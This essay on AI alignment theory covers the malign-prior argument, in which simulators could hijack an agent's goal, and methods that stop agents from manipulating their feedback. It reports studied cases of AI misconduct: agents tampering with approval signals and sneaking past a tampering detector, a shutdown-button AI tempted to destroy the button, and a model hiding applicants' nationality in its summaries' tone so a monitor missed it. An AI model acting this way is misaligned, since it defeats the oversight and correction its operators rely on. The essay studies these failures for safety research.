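A hypothesis in which the AI is being simulated can satisfy both kinds of constraint and still let a stranger set the goal. Suppose the fruit robot suspects that its whole history, including everything its owner said before the launch, is a computation on somebody else's machine. The people running that machine would have come before the record and be among its causes. In QACI, the question, the answer and the first instance of the AI would still come in the right order inside the simulation. In PreDCA, the simulators would count as precursors, because they could have prevented the robot's code from running by leaving their machine off.

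The simulators also decide what happens next. If the record covers only apples and pears, the robot has to work out what the owner would have said about mangoes. Under the simulation hypothesis, she would have said whatever the simulators chose. The robot could ignore such hypotheses if they were very unlikely, but according to the malign-prior argument, an agent with a simplicity prior might find them more likely than the ordinary account of its past.

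### From a short program to a simulated record

Christiano warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) that an agent with far greater resources might be simulating the person whose behaviour we want to describe. That agent could control her surroundings, and through them her answers, without her noticing. He later developed an argument about the Solomonoff prior, the standard mathematical version of a simplicity prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out that argument in detail.

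The Solomonoff prior covers every program that runs without input. If a program p is L(p) bits long, the probability of a string x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p))

where the sum runs over the programs that print x. To predict the bit after 0101, one compares P(01010) with P(01011). If x is the robot's record, each program that prints it is a hypothesis about where the record came from, and whatever the program prints next is that hypothesis's prediction. The argument then goes as follows:

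1. The prior takes no account of how long a program runs. A program that simulates a whole universe can be shorter than one that simulates a single street, because the universe may have started in a simpler state than the street is in now.
2. The program must also specify which part of the universe to print. For one woman's answers on one planet, this takes many bits.
3. Some very short programs produce universes in which intelligent beings evolve and spread. Some of these beings may want influence over other universes.
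4. They can work out their own physics, guess where a short program would read its output, and control what happens there.
5. They use those places to write out records on which somebody elsewhere is basing an important decision. They keep the predictions accurate until the decision arrives, and then continue the record in the way that suits them.

Xu explains the detour through another universe using an invented version of Python in which a programmer has to type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write most programs is then to type "exec" with each letter repeated ten times, followed by ordinary Python in quotation marks. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass them. Similarly, the shortest description of the record may include a description of another universe whose inhabitants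 have their own plans for the record.

He estimates how many bytes the third step takes by using the game of life, the grid of cells in the Alignment Research Center's glider example. The rules take about 4 bytes, a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square takes 8, and an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals takes 2. He rounds the total to 16 bytes and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000. Nobody has shown that any pattern of this size leads to intelligent life.

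A program whose predictions are honest at first and hostile later need not be longer than one whose predictions stay honest. The beings in the program think of the plan themselves, so the change follows from their physics, without extra bits to specify it.

### What a difference of twenty bits does

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot compares two hypotheses that both reproduce its record exactly.

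| Part of the description | Ordinary history | Simulated history |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the universe | 400 bits | 130 bits |
| How to get from there to the record | 300 bits | 550 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 680 bits |

If one hypothesis is k bits shorter than another, the robot considers it 2ᵏ times as likely. The simulated history is 20 bits shorter, so the robot considers it about a million times as likely. A longer record wouldn't change these odds as long as both hypotheses keep predicting it correctly. But the result depends heavily on the 550-bit figure.

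| Bits from the simulators' universe to the record | Lead of the simulated history | Probability of the ordinary history |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | 20 bits | 0.0001% |
| 560 | 10 bits | 0.1% |
| 570 | 0 | 50% |
| 580 | −10 bits | 99.9% |
| 590 | −20 bits | 99.9999% |

Raising that figure from 560 to 580, a change of less than 4%, shifts near-certainty from one hypothesis to the other. Nobody knows any of the four numbers in the first table that accurately. Physicists don't have the final laws of our universe, and nobody can say how often civilizations in other universes would want to run such simulations. The lengths also depend, sometimes heavily, on the programming language.

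The simulators can benefit from this last fact by concentrating on people whose version of the prior gives the simulators' universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, and that one decision in a thousand is worth influencing. If both guesses are right, simulators who ignore all other cases gain a factor of between 10⁹ and 10¹², or 30 to 40 bits, which is more than any difference in the table.

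Running many simulations has a similar effect. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) quotes a comparison by Wei Dai. Dai supposes that the simulators' universe has the same laws as ours, so the bits needed to specify the laws cancel out. One simulation of our planet then has about as much weight as the planet itself, and a civilization that runs a trillion of them gives the simulation hypothesis an advantage of about 40 bits. Dai assumes that advanced civilizations commonly do this.

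Wyeth used to reject the argument because the simulators also have to pick our planet out of all the others. He changed his mind when he considered that the prior doesn't assume the data comes from a camera or a brain. Under the prior, data from the inside of a star is no less likely. The ordinary hypothesis therefore needs bits to specify an observer. Simulators care only about observers who make decisions, so the simulation hypothesis can leave out most of those bits. He is unsure whether this saves enough to make up for the bits needed to describe the simulators' universe.

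### The cost and difficulty of the attack

The simulators have to use computing power that they could put to other uses. Xu answers that one investment could give them influence over many universes, and that some civilizations would have far more computing power than others. Rival simulators might cancel each other out, but he thinks one simple universe could dominate any given version of the prior. A hundred equal rivals could also take turns by each acting with a probability of 1%, and each would lose less than 7 bits by doing so.

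The simulators also can't see which cells the program prints, so they have to guess. Xu reports Christiano's answer that the ordinary hypothesis has the same problem, because nobody installed the robot's camera where a short program could easily find it, while the simulators can at least try to choose such a place. One critic replies that beings with no information about the output can't do better than chance.

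The simulation hypothesis may weaken over time. Wyeth notes that the simulators would intervene only at important moments, which he takes to be moments with a short description. Fewer than about a billion moments can have a description under 30 bits long, so such moments become rare in a long enough history. An agent that lives through many of them without an intervention should eventually conclude that it isn't in this kind of simulation. But this could take many years, and the agent's fear would be greatest around the most important decisions. Dai adds that the simulators could stop each simulation after intervening and start another from an untouched copy, which would maintain the simulations' total weight.

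The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic problem in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument* (2024). No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it, and therefore can't work out what to do with their influence over it. At best they can simulate people who use a practical substitute. But people who want answers in a reasonable time would choose a substitute that favours fast programs. A program that simulates a whole universe before it prints anything is extremely slow, so the beings would have almost no weight in that substitute.

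One reply in the comments on nostalgebraist's essay compares the beings to one of ten experts on a government panel. The expert can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and act to win its trust, without simulating the other nine. The example shows that someone can sometimes manipulate a selection process without being able to carry it out. It doesn't show that the beings could predict a decision in another universe in enough detail to benefit from it, and nobody has a formal model that settles the question.

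### Changing the prior

A designer could deliberately favor fast programs. The speed prior adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program that runs for 2²⁰⁰ steps is penalized by an extra 200 bits. This penalizes programs in which simulators must first evolve and then simulate somebody else. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes this idea as attractive, since predicting a human in a box shouldn't require thinking about aliens, but its author doesn't expect the speed prior itself to work. Xu mentions an argument by the researcher Evan Hubinger that even a fast program may contain a search whose result is slower and has its own aims.

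A strict time limit is simpler. A commenter on Wyeth's essay proposes considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. If some program P* within these limits predicts the data well, the system's total error stays below about L(P*) bits, however long the system runs. Another commenter objects that the limit would usually exclude the program for our own universe as well as the one for the simulators' universe. The system would then have to rely on some efficient predictor, which might have aims of its own and could make its errors when they would help it most. Each time the system gives the truth a probability of only one in a thousand, its total error grows by about 10 bits. If P* is 700 bits long, the bound therefore allows about 70 such errors, and a hostile predictor might need only one.

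The designers could also choose the version of the prior at random, using very precise historical data. The simulators would have to reconstruct that history to know which version to target. If they can't, they lose the first 20 to 30 bits of their advantage in Xu's estimate. The defence fails if some simulators manage to reconstruct the history, or if simulators who favour different versions cooperate.

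A commenter on Wyeth's essay points out that the agent experiences a hostile hypothesis as an ordinary belief about what will happen, not as a threat, and that it has to use its beliefs to choose its actions. This is an objection to some readers' view that the agent should refuse to be influenced. Those readers argue that nobody would bother to simulate an agent that never gives in.

### Whether this matters for real systems

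No real system uses the Solomonoff prior, and it is disputed whether the prior is the ideal that real systems approximate. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) presents it as an attempt to meet two plausible requirements about computability, and argues that the attempt fails. He extends an argument by Hilary Putnam, who showed that for any computable method of prediction there is a computable sequence that it fails to predict. Sterkenburg also criticizes the claims that the prior justifies preferring simple theories and that it is a theoretical ideal for machine learning.

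But the attack may not need this prior. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi imagines an honest oracle that has to predict whether a president will be satisfied, ten years from now, with a decision to fight a neighbouring alien civilization or to accept its demands. Real decisions of this kind are rare, while short simulations of an oracle making one take little compute, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation and considers what the simulators would reward. If the aliens' values are more common than ours among advanced civilizations, it predicts that giving in will satisfy the president. A farmer in the surrendered territory objects that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that his life would be good evidence against a simulation if he existed, but it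 doubts that he does.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for probabilities instead of expected values. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for every real one, but the real one controls a billion times as many resources as each simulated one. Weighted by stakes, the real case counts a thousand times as much as all the simulations together, so the agent should act as if its world were real. But the designers would have to tell the agent how much each case matters, and *Some problems with making induction benign* is pessimistic about getting such a measure right before the agent can make ordinary predictions.

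Kosoy also thinks the attack applies far beyond the Solomonoff prior. In a review of Xu's essay, she argues that the attack threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that favours simple explanations and whose hypotheses are "cartesian", meaning that they directly describe what the AI will observe. Her example is a being whom seven wizards summon to save their world. The laws of that world explain everything the being sees, but not why it sees the world from its own position rather than a milkmaid's. The hypothesis that the being is simulated by someone interested in powerful decision-makers would explain both.

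A reader suggested that the AI could stop and ask for help whenever its hypotheses favor different actions. Kosoy answered that such an AI would never act, and that tolerating even a little disagreement would let the hostile hypotheses win, because they have so much more weight than the others. For instance, if a plan needed support from hypotheses with 99% of the weight, a lead of 7 bits would be enough for the hostile hypotheses to meet that threshold alone.

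Most participants in the debate don't expect the problem to arise soon. Matolcsi says it probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least in the intermediate term, and Wyeth guesses that the prior isn't malign "in practice". One commenter on nostalgebraist's essay expects an AI that develops out of a language model to be able to dismiss hostile simulators for itself, as people do. Christiano is more worried about ordinary neural networks. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, he argues that training a network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes the network generalize in ways people don't endorse. That could cause harm without any simulators, and the claim is much easier to test.

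The argument applies most directly to designs that explicitly use a simplicity prior to find a record and extend it, such as indirect normativity and QACI. Xu notes that if people used the Solomonoff prior to construct a utility function for the whole future, simulators would care about that decision more than almost any other. People who build these designs can't ignore the attack, though people who train language models probably can for now.

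### Discarding hypotheses with hostile precursors

Kosoy first replaces cartesian hypotheses with those of infra-Bayesian physicalism, under which the ordinary history is no longer penalized for having to point to the AI's camera. She then uses the precursor test as a filter. Under each hypothesis, the AI sorts its precursors into three classes.

| Class | Who should be in it | What the AI does |
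|---|---|---|
| Benign | Humans | Takes their goals into account |
| Irrelevant | Animals, earlier AIs and other non-human agents in our real past | Ignores their goals |
| Malign | Alien simulators | Discards the whole hypothesis |

The filter depends on Kosoy's missing classifier, which she hopes to base partly on measures of an agent's intelligence and computing resources. The classifier should find at least one malign precursor in most of the hostile simulation hypotheses, by weight. The share it must catch depends on how far these hypotheses lead the ordinary history. If they lead by 20 bits and the filter removes 99.9% of their weight, the rest still outweighs the ordinary history by about 1,000 to 1. To make the ordinary history 99% likely, the filter could miss only about one part in 100 million of their weight. The filter therefore has a realistic chance of working only if physicalism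 has already removed most of the lead.

Mistakes in the other direction would also be serious. The robot's precursors include real aliens, and if the classifier labeled them malign, the AI would discard the true hypothesis. The filter also seems to let through simulations run by humans, or by an AI that humans built, because it discards a hypothesis only if the precursors are definitely not humans, animals or earlier AIs. Our descendants might have reasons to interfere with a simulated past.

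Kosoy also assumes that a hostile agent can enter the AI only as part of a hypothesis. A reader objected that such an agent could arise in the procedure that updates the hypotheses, and might then favour those that describe the user slightly inaccurately. Kosoy's answer again relies on the learning algorithm that nobody has developed yet.

### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy's second answer might make the filter unnecessary. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about the probability of an event, if each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Kosoy conjectures something similar for an AI and its user. They should reach compatible beliefs if

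- they live in the same physical universe
- each can see what the other sees
- neither has a special place in the universe
- they start from similar priors
- and, perhaps, they have similar utility functions.

The idea is that a simulation good enough to fool the robot indefinitely would have to include its owner in detail, because the robot is in constant contact with her. The simulated owner would have the same evidence as the robot, so if the simulation hypothesis is reasonable for the robot, it is also reasonable for her. She would still be the user under that hypothesis, so the simulators could no longer gain control of the robot's goal by convincing it that they exist.

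Nobody has proved the conjecture, and its conditions are demanding. The robot can't observe everything that its owner does, and a person doesn't start from anything like a mathematically defined simplicity prior. The condition that the agents have similar goals could also make the argument circular, because the conjecture is supposed to ensure that the AI adopts the user's goals. Kosoy hopes that this circularity can be resolved favourably, as it can in some self-referential arguments in logic.

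She also worries about simulations that include only a rough version of the user. Matolcsi's oracle believed it was in one of these, where the farmer existed for a single sentence. An AI that takes such a simulation seriously has no second observer to agree with. If its standard for what counts as a user is low enough to include a sketch of a person, it can still find a user there, but the simulators will have decided what that user wants.

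## Making the agent ignore its influence on the evidence

A designer can change how the agent scores its plans so that it gets no credit for influencing what people say. This method keeps every new answer, whereas a closed record and a causal-history test both discard evidence. The fruit robot would still ask its owner what she wants and bring it to her. It would have no reason to persuade her first, because it would score its plans as if persuasion couldn't change her answer. The counterfactual oracle gets a similar indifference from a device that sometimes erases its answer, whereas here the designers build the indifference into the objective.

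### Holding the answer fixed

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, the lead author of the MIRI agenda, and Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher, proposed a formula for making an agent ignore its influence through a chosen channel, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. In the formula, A is the agent's action, C is the outcome, U(C) is the utility of that outcome, and B is the channel whose effects the agent should ignore. In their first example, C is a reward signal and B is the source code of the program that calculates it, so an agent that ignores B gains nothing by rewriting the code.

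Let d be the agent's current policy, written as a probability for each action, and let d′ be an alternative policy. The agent draws A from d and A′ from d′, and the alternative's score is

v_d(d′) = 𝔼[U(C)], with B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

The current policy, d, determines what happens in the channel, and the alternative policy determines everything else. The agent can settle on d only if no alternative scores higher than d. At least one such policy always exists, though it may be hard to compute.

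For the fruit robot, B is the owner's answer. Suppose its current policy is to ask honestly, so that she says "apples" half the time. Asking then scores 7, as before. To score persuasion, the robot assumes the same even split of answers and subtracts 1 for the effort, which gives 6, so it keeps asking. If its current policy were persuasion, her answer would always be "apples". With that answer held fixed, persuading scores 9 and bringing apples without persuading scores 10, so the robot would drop persuasion. Persuasion lowers the score by 1 whatever the robot assumes about her answer, so the robot never settles on it.

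Persuasion scored 4 under the rule that only her original wish counts. Here it scores 6, because the robot counts the effort but not the damage to its evidence.

### A game with a shutdown button

Taylor and Olah try the formula on an AI with a shutdown button. The designers want the AI to make paperclips if nobody presses the button and to shut down promptly if somebody does. B is whether somebody presses the button.

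| Action | Score if nobody presses | Score if somebody presses | What really happens to the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | Nobody presses it |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | The AI presses it |
| Make 10 paperclips | 10 | 0 | A human presses it |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | Nobody can press it |

If p is the probability that the button is pressed, the AI scores shutting down at 10p and making ten paperclips at 10(1 − p). Pressing the button itself scores 5p and destroying it scores 9(1 − p), so the AI never does either, as the designers intended. But no single action is stable. If the AI plans to shut down, it expects no press and so prefers to make paperclips, but once it plans to make paperclips, it expects a press and prefers to shut down. The only stable policy is to choose between the two at random with equal probability,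 which makes p equal to ½.

The AI then expects a score of 5, but its real score is always 0. It shuts down exactly when nobody has pressed the button and makes paperclips exactly when somebody is going to press it. It can't match its behaviour to the button's final state because it ignores how its behaviour affects the button. An AI that destroyed the button would have had a real score of 9.

### Armstrong's version and the lottery ticket

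Stuart Armstrong suggested a simpler rule in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. The agent chooses the action a that maximizes

Σ P(b | e) · 𝔼[U(C) | a, b, e]

where e is the evidence it has so far and the sum runs over the possible values b of the channel. An ordinary agent would use P(b | a, e), the probability of b given its action. Leaving a out makes the channel artificially independent of the action, as if someone had deleted the arrow from A to B in the causal graph.

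The agent no longer has to find a policy that is stable under its own assumptions. But to calculate P(b | e), it has to assume something about how it will behave, and this may differ from how it actually behaves. One commenter considers an AI that assumes it will act at random. Random actions give people no reason to press the shutdown button, so the AI is confident that nobody will press it and doesn't check.

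Another commenter found that an agent could exploit Armstrong's rule. The fruit robot could buy a lottery ticket and arrange for its owner to say "apples" if the ticket wins and "pears" if it loses. The rule keeps the probability of "apples" at one half. But she says "apples" only if the ticket wins, so the robot assigns a 50% chance to winning the jackpot. The commenter calls such a device an "infinite improbability drive".

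Taylor and Olah's formula prevents the trick because it sets B by intervention. If an outside intervention makes the owner say "apples", her saying it no longer implies anything about the ticket.

### Events that predict the answer

Intervening on the channel also cuts off information that the agent ought to use. A reader of Taylor and Olah's post raised this objection with a game about a coin, staples and paperclips, which also works with fruit. Suppose the owner tosses a coin each morning to decide on dessert, where heads always means apples, and the robot sees the result. The robot shops in the afternoon, and in the evening she tells it which fruit she wanted. The robot has no influence on the coin, so it should buy the fruit that the coin indicates, for an average of 7.

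Taylor and Olah's formula sets her answer independently of the coin, so under the formula a robot that follows the coin brings the right fruit only half the time.

| Policy | Score under the formula | Real average |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the coin | 3.5 | 7 |
| Always buy apples | 5 | 5 |

The robot therefore ignores the coin and buys apples every day. This problem would be more serious in a real system. Operators who are about to shut down an AI usually show signs of it first, such as asking worried questions. A well-designed AI would take those signs as evidence that its goal was wrong and limit the damage, but an AI that ignores its influence on the button in this way would disregard the questions.

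Armstrong's rule does better here because its probabilities depend on the evidence so far. Once the coin has landed heads, the robot expects "apples" and buys them. A commenter on his note combines this updating with Taylor and Olah's way of choosing the assumed behaviour, but warns that the resulting agent may not be reflectively stable, meaning it might want to change its own program. Before the toss, a robot that treats the answer as independent of everything else scores a coin-following successor at 3.5 and an apple-buying successor at 5, so it would have reason to rewrite itself.

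If the robot reasoned backwards from her answer to the coin, it could keep the information about the coin, since "apples" would imply heads. But the lottery trick depends on the same backward inference, so a satisfactory rule would have to let the robot infer that the coin landed heads without letting it infer that its ticket won. The natural distinction is that the robot arranged the link between the ticket and the answer but not the link between the coin and the answer. To apply this distinction, the robot would need a reliable causal model.

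### Finding the incentives in a diagram

Before removing an incentive, designers need to know where it is. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark some variables as the agent's decisions and others as its utility. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts:

post shown → user's opinion → clicks

A second arrow runs directly from the post to the clicks. The designers want the system to get clicks through this arrow, by choosing posts that suit the user, rather than by using polarizing posts to make the user's clicks more predictable.

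An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its effect on that variable, considered separately from its other effects, changes how much utility it gets. Under the ordinary objective, the fruit robot's best policy is to persuade its owner, which scores 9. If the robot persuaded her but she still gave the answer she would have given had it asked honestly, the score would fall to 6. The robot therefore has a control incentive over her answer.

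Designers rarely have the exact numbers that calculations like this need, but the diagram alone can show whether the incentive is possible. As with the apricot, the incentive can exist only if a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. Everitt and colleagues also prove that wherever there is such a path, some choice of numbers produces the incentive. Under the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a path runs through that outcome.

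Everitt and colleagues also define a response incentive, which an agent has on a variable when every optimal policy responds to changes in that variable. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school. If race affects which school a student attends, the predictions can respond to race even though it is not an input to the system. To meet the coin-flip objection, an agent needs a response incentive on the coin and no control incentive on the owner's answer.

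### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea to agents that act over many steps. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if that part is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for. A person's political views are delicate because nobody should tell a machine which views are better. The hardware that computes the reward is also delicate, because an agent that modified it might remove the penalty for doing so.

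The agent scores an action by the utility it would bring if the delicate variables Z took the values they would have had under some default action ā:

score(a) = 𝔼[U(a, Z_ā)]

This is a path-specific objective. It removes every path from the decision through Z to the utility, so the agent has no control incentive over Z by the test from *Agent Incentives*. The designers still have to choose the default, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it.

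| Default | What it could mean for the fruit robot |
|---|---|
| What Z would be under a trusted policy | Her tastes as they would develop if the robot only ever handed her a printed form |
| How Z tends to change by itself | Her tastes as they usually shift from year to year |
| Z at its present value | Her tastes today |

They consider a trusted policy the most principled choice, but it requires a simulator good enough to predict what she would have been like. Keeping Z at its present value is easy and works if Z rarely changes. Several older proposals are cases of this scheme. For example, an agent that judges every future by its current reward function holds that function at its present value.

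In Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is worth 1. The short route is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. The person's position is the delicate variable. To check the results, the researchers also calculated a score, hidden from the agents, that included a penalty of 11 for pushing the person.

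| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long way, unless it has pushed the person by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row doesn't push people out of its way, but it takes the short way once the person is in the river, no matter who cleared the path.

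tom4everitt and colleagues distinguish path-specific objectives, which "don't try to influence", from impact measures, which "try not to influence". An impact measure penalizes the agent when a person's preferences differ from what they would have been without the agent, so the agent has a reason to keep the person from developing new interests.

The objective is hard to calculate over several steps because an early event, such as a conversation, can affect the outcome both directly and through the person's preferences. The calculation has to use the event's real value for the direct effect and its default value for the effect through preferences, and no experiment can do both at once. Designers therefore need a simulator or extra assumptions about how the variables are related.

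### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

Path-specific scores require a causal model of the delicate variables, which designers of large neural networks seldom have. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) describes a training method that doesn't need one. At every step, the agent draws two actions from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, and training uses only the supervisor's approval of the action it asked about.

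Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can fetch an apple, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper with the display that shows the supervisor's approval, which deserves 0. Tampering adds 5 to the next number displayed. If the agent always receives feedback on the action it took, it sees 1 after fetching and 5 after tampering, so training favours tampering. Now suppose the agent chooses the action it takes and the action it receives feedback on independently, each with even odds. It then tampers half the time, whichever action the feedback is about, so tampering adds 2.5 to the average feedback for both actions. Fetching averages 3.5 and tampering averages 2.5, so fetching keeps its lead of 1.

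In general, if the true approval of the queried action k in state s is δ(s, k) and the tampering adds c, the average policy-gradient update is

𝔼[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)] = 𝔼[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)]

The term with c drops out because c doesn't depend on k, and the average of ∇ log π(k | s) is zero.

The researchers tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The distance between two blocks in the same world encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can falsify it by moving a block.

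| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
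| Feedback that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Agents trained on secure feedback still moved the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by bumping into them, so the best decoupled agent did no worse than an agent with no motive to tamper. But most of the improvement came from training on approval rather than from decoupling. Agents trained on approval look only one step ahead, so they don't set up opportunities to tamper. They still tamper when they come across an opportunity, and decoupling makes them do so less often.

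The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But the agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

Uesato and colleagues averaged only two runs per method and took the approval from a network trained on the true rewards, so their supervisor was far more reliable than a person. They also proved their result only for tampering that changes all feedback equally. They point out that some actions are "self-aggrandizing", meaning that taking the action raises approval of that same action. Persuasion could easily be like this. A robot that tells its owner that helping people make up their minds is kind might make her approve more of persuasion without raising her approval of anything else.

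In the earlier example, suppose tampering adds 5 only when the question is about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability t, it sees an average of 5t for tampering and 1 for fetching, so training favours tampering once t exceeds 20%. An agent that starts by tampering 1% of the time would see an average of 0.05 for tampering and learn to stop. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method works under weaker assumptions for this kind of reason, but they leave the proof to others.

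### Optimizing one step at a time

Looking one step ahead did much of the work in those experiments, and a later method from Google DeepMind relies on it entirely. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine "myopic optimization", in which training rewards each step only for its own score, with "non-myopic approval", in which an overseer judges how useful the step will be later. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions with a high total of present and future rewards,

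r_i + r_{i+1} + … + r_T

while MONA favours actions with a high value of

r_i + r_i^A

where r_i^A is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose early steps look worthwhile to the overseer. Demski had doubted that agents which take whatever action people approve of could compete with agents that plan ahead, and here the overseer does the planning ahead for them.

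In the influence diagram for MONA, no path runs from the present action through later states or rewards to the present score. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up later manipulation of its reward. It still has an incentive to influence the present approval, for instance by making a poor action sound promising.

The researchers compared the two methods in three settings, using the same step-by-step feedback for both.

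| Setting | Trick that takes several steps | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests for a program, then the program | Write correct tests that are too easy | Learned it and wrote worse programs | Scored lower on its own tests and higher on hidden ones |
| A language model summarizes a loan application, then decides from the summary | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary | Learned it without alerting the monitor | Decided about as well as is possible without knowing nationality |
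| An agent pushes a box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in a second box | Learned it | Pushed in one box |

In the first setting, one task is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides. A model could write ten correct tests in which the answer is always yes, and a program that always prints "yes" would pass them all. In the loan setting, the data was built so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way conveyed nationality through the tone of its summary. It called a Welsh applicant's expenses low relative to her income, but wrote that the same figures needed "careful consideration" for an otherwise identical English applicant. The monitor checked for mentions of nationality and found none.

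How the overseer forms her approval matters a great deal. In one variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each case, and its result determined the approval for the summary. The summarizing model soon learned to write for the frozen copy and again hid the applicant's nationality in the summary. The overseer therefore has to approve a step based on how useful it looks to her beforehand. If she rewards the first step based on the full outcome, she has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

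Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options between these extremes. The overseer could use a prediction market to forecast the reward from a step, but traders who spotted the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high reward, and she would approve the summary without knowing why it worked. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) begins to explore this range by experiment. It reproduces the published difference between ordinary training and MONA in the toy box-pushing world and adds several kinds of learned approval. It leaves open the harder question of how learned approval behaves when a language model has many ways to impress its overseer.

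MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model can, without any preparation, write a program that looks up the expected answers to the visible tests. Flattering a user in one reply is another example. Designers can make the steps smaller, but then somebody has to judge more of them. Removing the incentive for longer tricks also doesn't guarantee that they won't happen. An agent might take a first step because it looks good for other reasons and then find that a trick has become available.

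The method also reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. In theory, a MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly measures how well the expert could continue from each step, and it does as well as possible if the approval reflects perfect foresight. Approval from real overseers meets neither condition. In January 2025 the researchers thought the loss in performance wasn't yet justified, and recommended better monitoring for the systems of that time.

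### Errors in the causal graph

Objectives that delete a path work only if the designers have found all the paths. Suppose they hold the owner's answer fixed but also reward the robot for the stars she gives after dinner. Persuading her can no longer increase the robot's reward through her answer, but it still can through the stars, because an owner persuaded that she loves apples will rate apples highly. The robot keeps its incentive to change her beliefs until the designers treat the beliefs themselves as delicate.

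In the loan experiment, the applicant's hidden nationality reached the decision by a route of this kind. The monitor covered the explicit route through the words of the summary, but training produced another through the summary's tone. A path-specific objective does not protect against a route that is missing from its graph.

The default can also be wrong. A robot that assumes her tastes would have stayed as they are today ignores the possibility that she would have tired of apples anyway. If the default is instead that the robot never speaks to her, it again has to guess what she would have wanted after years without hearing from it.

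### Damage the agent doesn't intend

An agent that ignores its influence on a channel has no reason to be careful with it. Suppose the fruit robot can save 0.1 units of effort by leaving a bowl of apples on the counter, and the sight of them makes its owner say "apples" every time. The robot leaves the bowl there because its score is calculated with her answers held at their undisturbed values, so the saved effort raises it from 7 to 7.1. The result is worth 5.1 when measured by what she wanted before she saw the bowl.

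Farquhar, Carey and Everitt found the same problem when they trained a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. A path-specific objective slowed this change but didn't stop it, and the recommendations were not noticeably less accurate. Even a recommender that chose articles at random shifted users' tastes somewhat, and an accurate one shifted them more because it kept showing each user their favourite topics.

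Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that it withstands actions that aren't aimed at it. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives use as a mallet. The wiring of a reward signal might be stable in this sense, but it is less clear whether people's opinions are. Nobody knows how to prove stability in general, though finding one harmful accident is enough to disprove it.

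Other people can damage the channel too. Suppose an apple farmer sends leaflets that will make the owner say "apples" every time, and the robot could throw them away for a penalty of 0.1. A robot that takes her answer as given expects 10 if it does nothing and 9.9 if it throws the leaflets away, so it leaves them. A robot whose goal was her original wish would throw them away. The leaflets would make her answer useless as evidence, leaving the robot with an expected 5, but without them it could ask honestly and expect 6.9.

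This is why Yudkowsky put more trust in an agent that has identified the apricot as the cause of its reward than in one that has only learned to leave the button alone. The first agent has a reason to stop a stranger from pressing the button, because the button would then no longer provide evidence about apricots.
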